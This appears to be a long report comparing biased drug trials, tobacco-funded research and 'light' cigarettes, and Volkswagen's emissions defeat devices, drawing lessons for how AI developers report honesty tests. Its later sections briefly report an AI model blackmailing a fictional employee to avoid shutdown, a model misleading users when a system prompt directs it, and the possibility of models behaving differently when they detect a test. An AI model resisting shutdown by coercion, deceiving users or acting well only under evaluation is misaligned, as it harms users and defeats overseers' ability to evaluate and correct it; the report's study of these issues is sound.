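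The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the other studies reported that the product worked, for example, about 76% of the sponsored ones would.

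The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether the researchers had assigned patients to groups properly, and they reported adequate blinding more often. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. Lundh and colleagues inferred that sponsorship creates a bias that the standard checks miss. This makes sense, because those checks mostly assess whether researchers carried out a comparison fairly, and a trial with perfect blinding can still give the rival drug at a poor dose.

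The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, said it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim was stronger than the review's own grading of the evidence, which was moderate for results and low for conclusions. Academics also gain from striking findings, so their summaries need some of the same caution.

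Heres and colleagues credited industry trials with good data management, regular audits and detailed knowledge of the drug. They noted that independent trials were often too small, and the nine independent trials in their sample had between 9 and 113 patients per group. A company may also get more good results because it pays for large trials only when it expects the drug to work. Some of the gap would then come from sensible choices about what to test, although this cannot easily explain why trials comparing the same two drugs favored different ones depending on the sponsor.

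More recent trials still tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these rates may overstate how often ordinary trials succeed.

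### What doctors could not see in the journals

Comparing sponsored with independent trials cannot show how much of the gap comes from unpublished results. To measure that, researchers need a list of every trial, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list. Before a company runs a trial that it intends to use in support of an application to sell a drug, it must register the trial with the FDA and specify the exact methods. The company later submits the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves.

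Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the medical journals against these files. They searched for articles matching 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. When they found no article for a trial, they asked the company whether one existed, if necessary by certified letter.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the result as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
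|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful. Eleven articles presented some other positive result as though it were the primary outcome, and nine of them omitted the failed primary outcome altogether.

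These omissions made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Researchers often express a drug's effect as the difference between average scores on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. If scores follow a bell curve, the FDA figure implies that the average patient on an antidepressant did better than about 62% of those on placebo, while the journals' figure implies 66%. If the drugs had no effect, it would be 50%.

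The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that every fluoxetine trial had been published in a journal, whereas 67% of the bupropion trials had not. Reducing the published effects of all 12 drugs by the same proportion would therefore have underestimated some and overestimated others. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles, editors had rejected them, or both.

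Study 329 shows how long a misleading article can remain in circulation. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored this trial of its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that researchers gave 275 adolescents with major depression either paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. The resulting 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) contrasts that description with a later reanalysis. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft of the 2001 article, with limited input from the named authors.

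In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial's original data. MDedge reported that average depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The researchers also had the detailed case forms for about a third of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that they reclassified some side effects because of these forms, for instance from "mood lability" to the more serious "suicidality". The researchers concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

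In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal did not attach a formal warning to the Study 329 article until September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge later dismissed the critic's lawsuit against the publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

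### Registration and compulsory reporting

The main remedy has been to make researchers *register* each trial, which means entering its design and primary outcome in a public database before they know the result. Anyone can then see that the trial exists and compare the eventual article with the plan. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, recount how this became normal. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 but filled slowly. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and over five months in 2005 the registration rate rose by 73%. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and provided for a public database of basic results.

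*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by a US public body, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

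Outcome switching could account for much of the difference. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present those benefits as their main results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin said they could not show that registration had caused the change. They ruled out the explanation that later trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. The change could also have come from improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less to add, or from the Institute's closer involvement in running its trials.

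The study's tables show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened, so the researchers must have registered these trials after work on them had started. Registering late could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering at the outset. The study also provides little direct evidence about companies that test their own drugs, because a public body funded all the trials, although companies contributed money or medicines to at least 23 of the later ones.

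In a follow-up, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for company trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged half of the trials positive, much as before, and journals reported all 15 of these as positive. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, by a slightly different count from the one in the table. The remaining 8 show that the old methods were still in use. Six were never published, including five trials of one drug, vilazodone. The other two had failed individually and appeared only in a joint article, which got a significant positive result by combining their data and changing how dropouts were handled.

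The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect, at 0.29 against 0.24 in the FDA's files. The gap was half as large as the earlier one, and it fell from 32% of the FDA figure to about 21%. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared. They thought the new rules had probably played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. With only four drugs, a change in the habits of one or two companies could also have made a large difference.

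Enforcement of the 2007 law was weak. Turner and colleagues reported that more than $5 billion in uncollected fines had built up, which they blamed on a lack of political will. Many journals also continued to publish trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues preferred a stricter arrangement, Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the question and method before the study begins and provisionally decides whether to publish it regardless of the result. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

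The FDA's system is harder to evade, because the agency knows about the trials beforehand and can repeat the analysis. It protected approval decisions much better than it protected doctors, who mostly read journals. For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What carries over to honesty tests of AI models

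An AI developer makes many of the same choices as a drug company. It picks the test, much as a sponsor picks the patients and the primary outcome, and it picks the rival model and the settings it uses for that model. If it lets its own model reason at length but runs the rival on a faster setting, it does what drug companies did when they capped olanzapine at 15 mg. It may also have spent weeks finding the prompt that suits its own model and then given the same prompt to the rival.

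Much like a drug company switching outcomes, a developer can calculate the hallucination rate with both denominators and then decide which figure to publish. Refusals and crashed runs raise the same problem as patients who drop out of a trial, because the developer has to decide whether to count them as failures or exclude them. None of this shows that a particular developer has abused these choices. But sponsored drug trials passed the standard checks and still favoured the sponsor, so good technique is not enough to rule out abuse.

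Unpublished tests are harder to trace in AI than in medicine. Turner and colleagues could compare the share of antidepressant trials that appeared positive in journals (94%) with the share the FDA judged positive (51%) only because the FDA had complete records of the trials. No regulator has comparable records of developers' honesty tests. A drug trial also involves hundreds of patients and their doctors, so many people outside the company know about it, whereas a developer can run an honesty test in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing.

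This also makes registration easier to cheat. To learn the result before registering, a drug company would have to pay for an extra trial. An AI developer could run the test privately, see that the model does well, then publish a plan and run the test again. On the other hand, a developer that publishes its own system card cannot blame a journal editor for a missing result.

Later corrections are less useful for AI models than for drugs because models are replaced sooner. Paroxetine did not change between 2001 and 2015, so the reanalysis of Study 329 still mattered to doctors who were prescribing it. If a reanalysis of a developer's honesty tests took even one year, most customers would probably have stopped using the model by then.

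Outsiders can test an AI developer's claims more easily than a drug company's. Repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes patients to risk, whereas anyone with an account can put a few hundred questions to a publicly available model within days. They can check whether different questions and prompts produce a figure close to the published one, though they cannot recover the runs that the developer left out.

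## Tobacco companies: funded research and machine-tested "light" cigarettes

Drug companies exaggerated the benefits of medicines that often did some good, but tobacco companies had a harder case to make because their own research had already linked smoking to disease. They defended their sales by funding research that sustained doubt about that link and by using official test results to sell "light" cigarettes. The test results were accurate but a poor guide to what smokers would inhale.

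### Paying for research and doubt

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts that the heads of six American tobacco companies then hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. At a meeting in December 1953 they agreed to use scientific research to counter the evidence against smoking.

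The tobacco companies began with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in over 400 newspapers in 1954 and reached about 43 million readers. In it, they accepted people's health as "a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate with those who protected it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) notes that the companies privately acknowledged the findings they questioned in public.

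The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay independent scientists, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By 1986 the Council could truthfully claim that it had spent over $130 million and that nearly 2,600 scientific papers had resulted. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over cigarette deaths and injuries, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school that had received the Council's grants.

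Much of the research was sound. The Committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. A check of his methods would have found nothing wrong, but the companies valued his work because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking.

Outsiders could see the grants and advertisements but did not know the reasons for them until lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal documents. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had broken a federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

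### Who wrote the reviews of passive smoking

In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that other people's tobacco smoke causes lung cancer in adults. The National Academy of Sciences came to similar conclusions at about the same time, according to the National Cancer Institute (1999). Yet articles that reviewed the research continued to disagree. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, set out to explain this. (Lisa Bero was later the senior author of the Cochrane review of industry-sponsored drug studies.)

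The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes 106 reviews of passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. It reports that authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not have allowed for this difference.

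The 88 is an odds ratio, which does not mean 88 times the probability. If unaffiliated authors had concluded that passive smoking was harmless in 10% of their reviews, the odds of that conclusion would have been 1 to 9. Odds 88 times as high are 88 to 9, or a probability of about 91%. With only 106 articles, the exact ratio is very uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to have produced such a large gap.

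The gap does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could have looked for and hired scientists who already doubted the danger. Readers of the reviews would have been misled just as badly in that case.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to see how far a company could mislead people without falsifying anything. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the familiar one, which works half the time. Policymakers do no tests themselves, but hear from some of the scientists and from a "propagandist" who wants them to prefer the worse treatment. In one version, the propagandist does no research either. He reads all the scientists' results and passes on only those that happen to favour his side.

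Suppose, for example, that ten scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients a month, and that its true success rate is 55%. A policymaker thinks the rate is either 55% or 45%, and starts out 25% confident that it is 55%. Each success she hears about multiplies her odds by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Her final confidence therefore depends only on how many more successes than failures she hears about.

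On average, each scientist records one more success than failure per month. If the policymaker follows two scientists, she hears of two extra successes a month and slowly approaches the truth. But about 26% of such small studies will have more failures than successes by chance. Each month, the propagandist finds about two of these among the eight scientists the policymaker does not follow and shares them with her. Together they contain about 6.3 more failures than successes. She now hears of about four more failures than successes each month, and becomes more and more certain that the better treatment is worse.

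| Scientists the policymaker follows | Her confidence in the better treatment after five months, without the propagandist | With the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 98% | 49% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

These figures assume average luck every month, and real cases would vary. The policymaker is safer if she follows more scientists, because they outweigh the propagandist and leave him fewer results to add. Larger studies also protect her. If each scientist treated 100 patients a month, she would be almost certain of the truth within two months, even if she followed only two of them. Weatherall and colleagues found the same two protections in their simulations.

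In another version of the model, the propagandist does his own studies and publishes only the ones that suit him. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, of which there would be about 450. A single study of all 1,000 patients would have less than one chance in a thousand of favouring the worse treatment. An AI developer could similarly divide 1,000 test questions into many small categories and advertise only those in which its model did well.

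The policymaker mistakenly treats a selection of results as a fair sample. Milgrom's sceptical buyer knows she is dealing with a seller, so she would ask what he had left out. But the Committee's 1954 pamphlet went to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, and a doctor who received it might have taken it for a neutral summary from a research body.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present controversial topics in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used this rule to insist on airtime for research that favoured it. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side, policymakers never learned the truth faster than when he reported two results chosen at random, and they often learned it much more slowly.

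Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove that this is what happened with tobacco. Smoking was an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway. But the documents show that the companies tried to mislead people in this way, and the model shows the strategy could have worked.

A company can also bias research without hiding or selecting any results. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called this *industrial selection* in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). As Weatherall and colleagues explain it, scientists in a field often have their own good reasons for using different methods, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods, so they can publish more, run larger studies and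 train more students, who go on to use the same methods.

Holman and Bruner use a class of heart drugs as an example. Some researchers, funded by companies, measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they did. Other researchers later counted deaths and found that the drugs increased them.

Suppose ten laboratories use a method that favours a product 80% of the time, and ten others use a method that favours it 20% of the time. If each laboratory publishes one study a year, half the results will be favourable. If grants allow the first ten to publish three studies a year each, 26 of the 40 results, or 65%, will be favourable, even though no scientist has changed their mind or withheld anything.

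### The smoking machine and "light" cigarettes

The tar and nicotine figures in cigarette advertisements came from the Cambridge filter method, in which a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, told manufacturers that they could publish these figures if they kept proper records and made no claims about health. The FTC later explained in a Federal Register notice (2008) that it did so because most public health officials believed at the time that less tar meant less lung cancer. It knew that the machine did not smoke as people do, but it wanted a uniform test so that smokers could compare brands.

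Manufacturers could lower a cigarette's score by making tiny holes in its filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke the machine collected. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine did not do. They also *compensated* for the weaker smoke by taking bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, because they needed a certain amount of nicotine. If air made up half of each puff, the machine's 35-millilitre puff would contain 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who covered the holes, or who left them open but took a puff twice as large, would get 35 millilitres of smoke, as much as from an ordinary cigarette.

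The companies called their cigarettes "light" or "ultra low" based on the machine's figures, although the FTC had never defined or approved these terms. In 2001 an expert panel assembled by the National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health.

The companies knew about compensation long before the notice. In a statement attached to it, FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote that their own research had indicated decades earlier that a lower score did not mean smokers inhaled less smoke, and that they had never presented this research to the agency. He quoted Judge Kessler's finding that the companies "internally recognized that low tar cigarettes are not less harmful than full-flavor cigarettes". She ruled that they had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking.

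In 1997 the FTC proposed changes to the machine test, and the companies argued for keeping it as it was. In 2008 the FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance. Of the 36 comments it received, 27 supported the proposal and seven opposed it, including those of the four major American manufacturers. The manufacturers argued that consumers needed a uniform test, and Philip Morris warned that without one each company might choose its own method. Lorillard suggested disclaimers such as "results may vary".

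A uniform test was reasonable because it kept companies from choosing whichever method made their products look best. But the figures misled smokers who thought that switching to a cigarette with half the tar on its label would halve the tar they inhaled. The FTC called the figures "confusing at best" and withdrew the guidance in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it. It also told advertisers to stop using the phrase "per FTC Method", because the phrase made the government appear to endorse the figures.

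The case of light cigarettes is more useful to buyers of AI models than that of the Council, because nobody had to falsify a tar figure or hide a study to mislead smokers. Anyone who repeated the test would have got the same figure. A developer can likewise report an accurate honesty score, from a public test with fixed rules, that does not predict how the model behaves in use. A model may answer short factual questions honestly but mislead people in a long task, or when a customer's system prompt tells it to, as Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes did. Repeating the original test would not reveal this, so someone has to test the model under the conditions in which customers use it.

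Smokers made the machine tests unreliable by changing how they smoked. An AI model may itself behave differently if it detects a test. In that respect it is more like a car with a defeat device, which cuts emissions only during a test.

### Corporate money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla compared the tobacco companies' funding of universities with that of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least two of these companies had been top-level sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for such a company. Leaked documents showed that Google's public relations staff had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

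Such ties give companies a way to influence research. Comparing the conclusions of affiliated and unaffiliated authors would measure how much the research has changed, which counting ties does not. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research whether or not companies intend it to. They do not claim that technology companies have this intention, and they note that historians know the tobacco companies' intentions only because of documents from lawsuits.

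They also say they chose the comparison partly for readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence about Google, though it may help readers notice a problem they had taken for granted. Google's response to one of its critics provides a better argument. When the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit group, published work critical of Google, the company questioned it because the group received money from Oracle, which stood to gain. By that reasoning, Google's money is a reason to doubt the AI research it funds.

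Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that industry manipulation of research on information technology is "already well underway". They also criticise lenient disclosure rules, which would leave readers unaware of who paid for a study, as readers of the reviews of passive smoking were.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tactics. They listed 27 ways companies and governments can bend regulation in the industry's favour, including lobbying, funding research and playing down risks. They counted 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

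The count is a poor guide to how often companies use each tactic. Two people read each article separately, and at first they identified exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The count also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about whether the tactics changed any regulation. Many of the instances concerned privacy, copyright or competition law, so they have little bearing on whether developers tell the truth about their models' honesty.

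Their review of earlier work, which is more relevant here, describes technology companies paying academics who also hold university posts, sponsoring doctoral programmes, and controlling so much of the data and computing power that critical research is hard to do without them. Industrial selection could therefore happen in AI without anyone planning to mislead. If a developer gave grants and free access to researchers who test honesty with short factual questions, while those who study long tasks had to pay for their own work, the published results would gradually look better even if no model had become more honest.

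### What the comparison cannot prove

In November 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. In the same interview, Fortune (2025) reported, he called for heavier regulation of AI.

The comparison is convenient for Anthropic, which advertises its openness about risk. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to boost the company's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He replied that people could already verify some of the company's claims and the rest would depend on the future.

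Anthropic's staff also described to the programme an experiment in which Claude discovered that it was about to be shut down and tried to blackmail a fictional employee. Publicising its own product's bad behaviour weakens the comparison between Anthropic and the tobacco companies, which in 1954 ran advertisements that cast doubt on research they privately accepted.

How much weaker depends on what else the developer knows. Anthropic added that almost all the popular models from other companies had also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after some changes. Both statements may be true, but they soften the admission. Publishing some unfavourable results also doesn't prove that a company has published all of them. The Council for Tobacco Research could cite thousands of genuine papers while the companies concealed what they knew about compensation.

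An AI developer's funding of research should hardly change anyone's belief that it is hiding a known harm. A company with something to hide has a reason to fund universities, but so does one that wants to hire their graduates, improve its products or look respectable, and both would probably do it. The case against the tobacco companies was strong because documents showed that they had denied in public what they accepted in private.

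No comparable archive exists for AI developers. Outsiders have only occasional leaks, such as the Google documents, and whatever the companies choose to publish. The lack of an archive does not clear the developers, since investigators in the 1970s could not read the tobacco companies' files either. Those files mainly showed what the companies had known and intended. Doctors outside the industry had published evidence that cigarettes cause cancer by 1953, four decades before the files came out. Researchers can similarly learn a good deal about a model's honesty by testing it themselves, but they would need the developer's files to learn whether the developer knew of a problem and denied it.

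## Car makers: emissions in the laboratory and on the road

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to American regulators that its diesel cars contained software meant to cut pollution only during official tests. The makers of "light" cigarettes could blame smokers' habits for the gap between test results and actual use, but Volkswagen had designed its cars to perform differently in tests. Other car makers also published laboratory figures that drivers could not match on the road, often without breaking any rule.

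### How the software detected a test

Before selling a new model, a car maker has to show that the car meets pollution limits. Technicians place the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km with frequent stops. Contag, Li and colleagues write in *How They Did It* that regulators publish these patterns so that independent laboratories can repeat the tests. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly how the car will be driven during the test.

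Contag and colleagues obtained engine-control software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Volkswagen's software calculated a variable with the harmless-sounding name "acoustic condition". A value of 1 put the engine into a clean test mode, and 0 put it into normal driving mode.

When the engine started, the software set the variable to 1 if a few temperatures and the air pressure were within wide limits, as they were on most ordinary journeys. It then checked the distance travelled against several stored test patterns, each of which gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by each moment of the test. If a test required between 5 and 6 km in the first ten minutes, for example, a car that had gone 9 km on a motorway in that time could not be taking that test. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every stored pattern, the software switched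 to normal mode.

Some later versions also checked the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn when the car is on rollers. If the driver turned it more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled out the patterns with the loosest distance limits.

The software could be crude because it only had to avoid mistaking a test for a drive, which could make the car fail. The opposite error just made the car run cleanly for longer than necessary. General Motors had relied on a simpler clue in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, and whenever a driver turned it on, the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture. This cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

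Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limits for nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that harm health. An engine produces less NOx if it takes in some of its own exhaust gas, but more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, against the 120,000 the rules required. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers who began work on a new diesel engine in 2006 realised they could not meet stricter American limits and still attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat.

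Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found 406 potential defeat devices, which are mechanisms that make a car behave better under test than in use. For 247 of these, the researchers confirmed automatically that the test variable changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas.

Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X. It made the car clean out its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The standard European test lasted less than 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test or had emission controls that worked only during one. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had created both devices and that the car makers had enabled them.

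### How a road test exposed it

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an independent research institute, commissioned West Virginia University to study how such cars performed in American conditions. American law did not then require road tests of ordinary cars. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work, reported a budget of about $69,000.

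The team reported its results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). They rented two diesel cars and got a third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare the cars for the test. They fitted each with a portable device that measured its exhaust and drove it on five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, a mountain road, and the city centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove car B about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. A state laboratory tested cars A and B on rollers.

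| Car | NOx on the five routes, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in the laboratory, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 | about 50% |
| B | 5 to 20 | about 40% |
| C | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road | not tested |

Unusual driving could not explain these results. The route through central Los Angeles was almost the same as the one on which engineers had based the official American test. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than the cold engine used at the start of the laboratory test. Car B averaged six times the limit overall, but it met the limit at a steady 120 km/h on flat stretches of the long trip, so a test done only there would have missed the problem.

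Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud. They left out the cars' makes and warned that three cars could not support general conclusions. They also suggested a technical reason for some of car A's emissions, which rose further while the car burned soot out of its filter. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

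The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator then tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the Department of Justice, employees spent more than 18 months offering innocent technical explanations they knew were false. Meanwhile, Volkswagen improved the cheating software. Its engineers suspected that running too long in clean mode was damaging the exhaust system, so they made cars start in normal mode and switch to clean mode only when they detected a test. The company told customers and regulators that this update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

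Volkswagen finally admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA's first formal notice, on 18 September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). In November, Volkswagen told the agency that all the larger diesel engines it had sold in the United States since 2009 also had a defeat device. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final total at about 590,000 cars, with emissions up to 40 times the limit.

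Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*) and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With two earlier settlements over the cars, of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the American total was about $20 billion.

The fraud lasted so long partly because regulators depended on what Volkswagen told them. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* explains that a manufacturer seeking certification had to list every device, including software, that adjusted the emission controls, and Volkswagen left out the software it used to cheat. According to Scientific American, most cars use such software lawfully, for instance to get more power on a steep hill. Regulators therefore could not simply ban it and needed to know what each adjustment was for, which the manufacturer knew best.

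### Lawful tuning and the gap in fuel figures

A car maker can also get a flattering test result without software that detects the test. The ICCT measured the effect in a series of reports on carbon dioxide. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so researchers can compare the official figures with drivers' own fuel records. The 2018 update of the ICCT's *From laboratory to road* drew on data for about 1.3 million cars from eight European countries and found that new cars in 2017 used on average 39% more fuel than their official figures implied. The gap had been 9% in 2001, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*.

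Official emissions of new European cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding each year's gap between laboratory and road emissions gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of only 11%. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* similarly reported that the gap had cancelled about two-thirds of the official improvement. A buyer who compared the official figures for an old car and a new one would have expected to save far more fuel than she did.

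The European test gave car makers plenty of room to tune their cars to it. Thompson and colleagues used a standard measure of how hard a car accelerates, on which the European test scored 0.15 and their Californian routes scored 0.24 to 0.33. An engine designed to be efficient under gentle acceleration would therefore do better in the test than with most Californian drivers. The car also stood still for a quarter of the test. A system that switches off the engine when the car stops would save fuel in the test and in real city traffic but almost none on a motorway, so the test exaggerates its value to someone who mostly drives on motorways.

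American law banned devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect. But it allowed exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage, and European law was similar. This made it hard to infer fraud from high emissions alone. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Some of these cars may have had unlawful devices, but a manufacturer could also get such results by designing emission controls for the narrow conditions of the test.

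The gap in fuel figures grew much less in the United States. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* includes an ICCT statement that the figures given to American buyers accurately reflected average fuel use. From model year 2008, these figures came from five tests, which included fast driving, cold weather and air conditioning. Manufacturers find it harder to tune a car to five varied tests than to one gentle test.

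However, additional tests did not stop Volkswagen from cheating. Contag and colleagues found that its software also held patterns matching the American tests for fast driving and air conditioning. A wider range of published tests makes tuning for them less rewarding, but somebody who intends to cheat can add each new test to those the software looks for.

### European type approval and its reform

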